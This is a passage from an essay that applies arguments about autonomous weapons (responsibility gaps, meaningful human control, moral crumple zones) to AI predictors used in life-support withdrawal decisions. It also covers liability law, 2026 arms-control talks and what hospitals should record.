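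Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, made the argument from responsibility in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have surrendered. Its programmers may have warned the army about its limits, and could not foresee every choice of a system designed to learn. The commander who sent it knew there was a risk but could not control what it chose. Punishing the machine would achieve nothing. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which harm is caused through a machine and no person can fairly be held responsible for it. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can answer for the deaths.

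Hinds says the law already holds the commander accountable for any use of force. Sparrow asks whether that is fair. A commander who launches a weapon knowing that it might attack the wrong people is reckless, and one who did not check is negligent. A gap in responsibility exists only if the commander took every reasonable precaution and the weapon still did something nobody could have expected.

### If machines made fewer errors

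The main reply to all three arguments is that machines might kill fewer innocent people. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would block any attack the laws of war forbid. An expendable robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself. Jakob Kellenberger, then president of the ICRC, accepted in 2011 that a robot might behave more cautiously than a human, but doubted that anyone could program one to do so reliably in battle.

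The philosopher Linda Eggert asked in 2023 what matters besides the number of people harmed. Suppose soldiers would wrongly kill 100 civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would kill 60, but nobody could be held responsible for the 60 deaths. Eggert thinks it would be perverse to prefer the 100 deaths just because courts could punish someone for them. She also thinks being able to put wrongs right has value in itself, but leaves open how to weigh this against preventing harm.

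Some of the 60 victims may also be people whom soldiers would not have killed. If there are 25 of them, the weapons save 65 people and kill 25 others. Eggert makes this point mainly about driverless cars, but it also applies to hospitals. A predictor that reduced the total number of wrongful withdrawals could still cause the death of a man whose wife would have judged his wishes correctly.

Eggert argues that autonomous weapons should meet a stricter standard than soldiers do. People partly excuse a soldier's mistakes under fire because of fear and exhaustion, which a machine doesn't have. By the same reasoning, a hospital might forgive misjudgements by grieving spouses but refuse to use software that made the same mistakes equally often.

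She also doubts that the AI systems of 2023 had what she calls moral receptiveness, which means recognising moral conflicts, reasoning about unfamiliar ones, and caring about getting the answer right. She suggests that it may be essential in criminal sentencing and irrelevant in sorting recycling. Language models can now reason about unfamiliar moral conflicts at some length, so her point about caring holds up best.

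### Human control in name and in fact

Many governments and campaigners want a rule requiring meaningful human control over weapons, which means that a person must understand and direct each use of force, not merely approve it. The ICRC holds that what happens in each attack must be closely enough connected to what the person who activated the weapon intended. It does not consider it enough that people developed, deployed and activated the weapon. This allows some autonomy but requires limits on where, when and against what the weapon operates, and those limits have fairly close equivalents in a hospital.

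| Limit on a weapon | Equivalent for a model used in decisions about life support |
|---|---|
| Types of target | Only the kinds of patient on whom developers have tested it |
| Area and duration | One patient and one decision; the result lapses if the prognosis changes |
| Predictability and reliability | The hospital knows how often the model makes each kind of error on its own patients |
| Supervision and the ability to deactivate it | A named person can disregard the result, and the hospital can stop using the model |

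A human veto provides little control when operators lack the time and information to use it, as happened with the Patriot missile system. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Cummings, the engineer who wrote about automation bias, reports that the displays were confusing and often wrong, and that operators had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. They also lacked training in a complex system that acted unless somebody objected.

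Asaro says that a human decision is necessary but not sufficient, because the person also needs training, good information, time to think and accountability for the result. Someone who presses a button to approve each target on a list may be no better than an automaton.

A consultant usually has days to decide, but may have very little time for each patient. A consultant asked to review 12 predictions in an hour has five minutes for each, which is not enough to read a patient's emails, check whether sedation affected his tests and talk to his wife. A hospital that wants its consultants to have real control over the decision has to schedule enough time for these reviews.

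### Where the rules on weapons stand

The text the experts agreed on in September says compliance with international law requires human control and judgement. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States weakened other parts of it. The final version leaves out ethical considerations and any mention of predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. In October, 163 states supported a General Assembly resolution calling for negotiations. The five votes against it came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026).

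Countries then reached a compromise in Geneva on 21 November. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing themselves to binding rules. Government experts will draft the text and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once.

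The United States and China have reached a looser understanding. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI.) China's state news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported more vaguely that Xi spoke of working together to keep AI under human control.

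Bessent's wording would allow a good deal of autonomy. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, in The Straits Times, quotes him saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", which may not cover a single drone strike. Requiring humans to be "involved" is also a weak safeguard, since the Patriot operators were involved. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on what machines recommend. A hospital policy that only required a doctor to be "involved" in each withdrawal would have the same weakness.

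### The arguments at the bedside

Unlike an enemy soldier, a patient may have asked to be allowed to die, and his request can be what makes withdrawal right. His doctors are trying to do what is good for him, while an army is trying to defeat its enemy. The doctors usually have days to decide. Nobody at the bedside is his opponent, although a hospital short of beds may have an interest in the outcome.

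Another difference is that doctors can wrong a patient by continuing treatment, since they may be keeping him alive against his will, whereas an army that holds its fire does no wrong to the person it spares. A hospital that bars machines from deciding must therefore make sure that a person decides.

Consent is the difference that most affects Asaro's argument. Authority over medical treatment begins with the patient, whereas a soldier's authority to kill never came from the enemy. A man who could refuse a ventilator for any reason might also be entitled to tell his family to follow a program. But the 61-year-old man left no such instruction, so the law gives authority to his wife in Utah or to the consultant in England, either of whom can owe him duties and explain what was done. Unless he agreed to it, they should not pass that authority to a machine, which can do neither. Asaro's argument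 therefore still applies to patients who never consented, who are nearly all of those for whom anyone would want a predictor.

The argument from dignity is much weaker if the patient chose to let a machine decide. It can even support withdrawal, since leaving someone on a ventilator for months because nobody will decide also shows little respect. The argument matters most for patients with no relatives, whose treatment could end without anyone having thought about them as people. A hospital can answer the objection by having someone find out who the patient was and decide with that in mind. That person may still consult a prediction.

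The claim that machines would make fewer errors is harder to establish in intensive care than in war. Investigators can often find out that an air strike killed civilians, but after a mistaken withdrawal of life support, the patient has died as forecast and nobody can ask what he wanted. Even if trials on people who can still say what they want showed that a predictor was more accurate than relatives, a hospital could benefit from it without giving up accountability. A person has time to study the prediction, check it against other evidence and take responsibility for the decision.

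Sparrow's argument carries over best from weapons to hospitals. The patient's wishes and the doctors' good intentions don't give the son anyone to question about his father's death. A hospital that had five days and still left the decision to a machine also can't claim, as a commander facing incoming missiles can, that no human could have reacted quickly enough. Danaher would accept some responsibility gaps where every option is tragic, but even then a family can reasonably ask whether the decision rested on correct facts.

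### When the nearest person takes the blame

Requiring a signature closes the responsibility gap, but it can also put the blame on someone who had little control over what happened. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In an automated system, the nearest human may similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system and the company behind it.

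In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software had detected her several seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while the computer was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some blame because she had been looking at her phone. But the car was designed so that she would rarely have to intervene, and people are bad at staying alert in that situation.

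In a hospital, the consultant who signs the order is an obvious candidate for this role, and so is the man's wife. In Utah she makes the decision, so a hospital or developer could say that its software only offered information and that she chose. Yet she could not inspect the software and may have had no way to tell a good prediction from a bad one. Blame is fair only to the extent that a person had the knowledge, time and power to act differently.

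### Who answers for a wrongful withdrawal

Suppose doctors stopped the man's ventilator on the eighth day, partly because the model estimated a 70% chance that he would refuse treatment. A month later, his son finds a recent letter from his father asking for every possible treatment. The person who made the decision owes the son an explanation whatever caused the mistake, but who is at fault depends on the cause.

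| Why the prediction or decision was wrong | Who is at fault |
|---|---|
| The estimate was sound, and he was one of the 30 in 100 who would want to continue | Nobody, if everyone understood the risk |
| The software had reversed his answers to a questionnaire | The developer, and the hospital if a basic test would have revealed it |
| The hospital used the model for a kind of patient on whom nobody had tested it | The hospital, and the developer if it encouraged this |
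| The consultant ignored an email that contradicted the prediction | The consultant, and the hospital if it gave him no time to read it |
| The wife knew about the letter and hid it | The wife |

Several of them may share the fault, but a single number attached to a patient is not enough to determine how much belongs to each. In the first row, a hospital that accepts a 30% risk of error is responsible for that policy even when no individual has done anything wrong. The person who decided should be able to explain why that risk was acceptable for this man.

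### What the law provides

The law on AI in medicine is mostly older law applied to new tools. In the United States, the Uniform Law Commission's model act protects surrogates who make decisions in good faith, so a court would probably not hold the wife liable unless she had hidden the letter. The act also protects professionals who in good faith follow the decision of someone who appears to have authority. In *Doctors Hospital of Augusta v. Alicea* (2016), Georgia's supreme court refused to extend a similar immunity to doctors who had put a 91-year-old woman on a ventilator without following the wishes of her appointed agent. By analogy, a doctor who followed a predictor instead of the surrogate might lose the protection.

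Doctors are generally liable for negligence if they fall below their profession's standard of care and this harms the patient. The legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out in 2019 that this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. When Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 American adults to judge invented cases as jurors might, doctors reduced their risk of liability by accepting a computer's advice to give standard treatment. Rejecting its advice to depart from standard treatment gave them no similar protection. A doctor who fears a lawsuit may therefore find it safer to agree with the machine when it recommends the standard course, but there is no standard course for a patient whose wishes are unknown.

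Hospitals can be liable for their employees' negligence and for choosing or maintaining equipment badly. Developers are harder to hold liable in the United States, where courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Michelle Mello and Neel Guha, who studied American court decisions involving software, advise hospitals to watch for contracts that shift liability from the developer to the hospital. A hospital that signs such a contract may have to pay for defects it could not have found.

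The EU has gone further with its new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A developer can be liable for a defect that causes death even if the developer was not negligent. Courts can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume that the software was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not apply in Britain. In 2025 the EU dropped a separate proposal on liability for AI.

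Proving that a mistake caused harm may be the hardest part of any claim. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor's delay in diagnosing cancer had cut a man's chance of survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim for the lost chance because he would probably not have survived anyway. Suppose defective software reports a 2% chance of recovery for 100 patients whose true chance is 20%, and doctors withdraw treatment from all of them. About 20 would have recovered, but none of the 100 families could show that their relative probably would have, as this rule requires. Some American states award damages in proportion to the chance lost. Washington's supreme court let an early claim of this kind proceed in 1983, in a case where the chance had fallen from 39% to 25%.

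Lawsuits alone would therefore give developers and hospitals too little reason to prevent this kind of error. Eggert argues that people can owe compensation for a harm without being morally to blame for it, which suggests a partial remedy. Hospitals and developers could pay into a fund that compensates families when an investigation finds that a defect contributed to a withdrawal. Families would not have to prove that the patient would have lived. New Zealand already compensates many injuries caused by medical treatment without requiring proof of negligence. The duty to explain would remain, and a regulator would still need the power to take a faulty model out of use.

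### What the hospital must record

Neither courts nor a fund can help if nobody can reconstruct what happened. The hospital should already have a signed statement of the reasons for withdrawal, along with the views the relatives gave before they saw the prediction. To find an error and trace its source, it should also record:

- the model's name and version, and keep a copy that investigators can run again
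- every input, with its date and the person or database that supplied it
- the exact question the model answered and the prognosis it assumed
- the result as the doctors and family saw it, including any passages quoted as evidence
- how often the model had made each kind of error among the hospital's own patients
- sedatives and anything else that could have distorted the tests behind the prognosis
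- who saw the prediction, and when
- who made the decision, under what authority, and how long they had to consider it
- when staff stopped each treatment and how the patient responded
- any evidence about the patient's wishes or condition that came to light later

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their automatic logs for at least six months. That minimum is too short for decisions about life support, because the son might find his father's letter after a year, and families in England normally have three years to bring a claim. The records also contain private messages, so the hospital should restrict access to them and record who reads them.

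Suppose the developer announces a year later that one version of the model reversed the answers to a question about dependence. The hospital searches its records and finds 40 patients whose predictions came from that version. When investigators run the corrected model on the same inputs, the predictions for nine patients change from probably refusing treatment to probably wanting it. Doctors had withdrawn life support from six of the nine. In two of those six cases, the relative who decided had wanted treatment to continue before seeing the prediction, so the defect may well have changed the decision.

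The hospital needs those records to tell these two cases from the rest of the 40. They also let it explain to all six families what went wrong and who was responsible, and tell the two relatives who changed their minds that the software had misled them.
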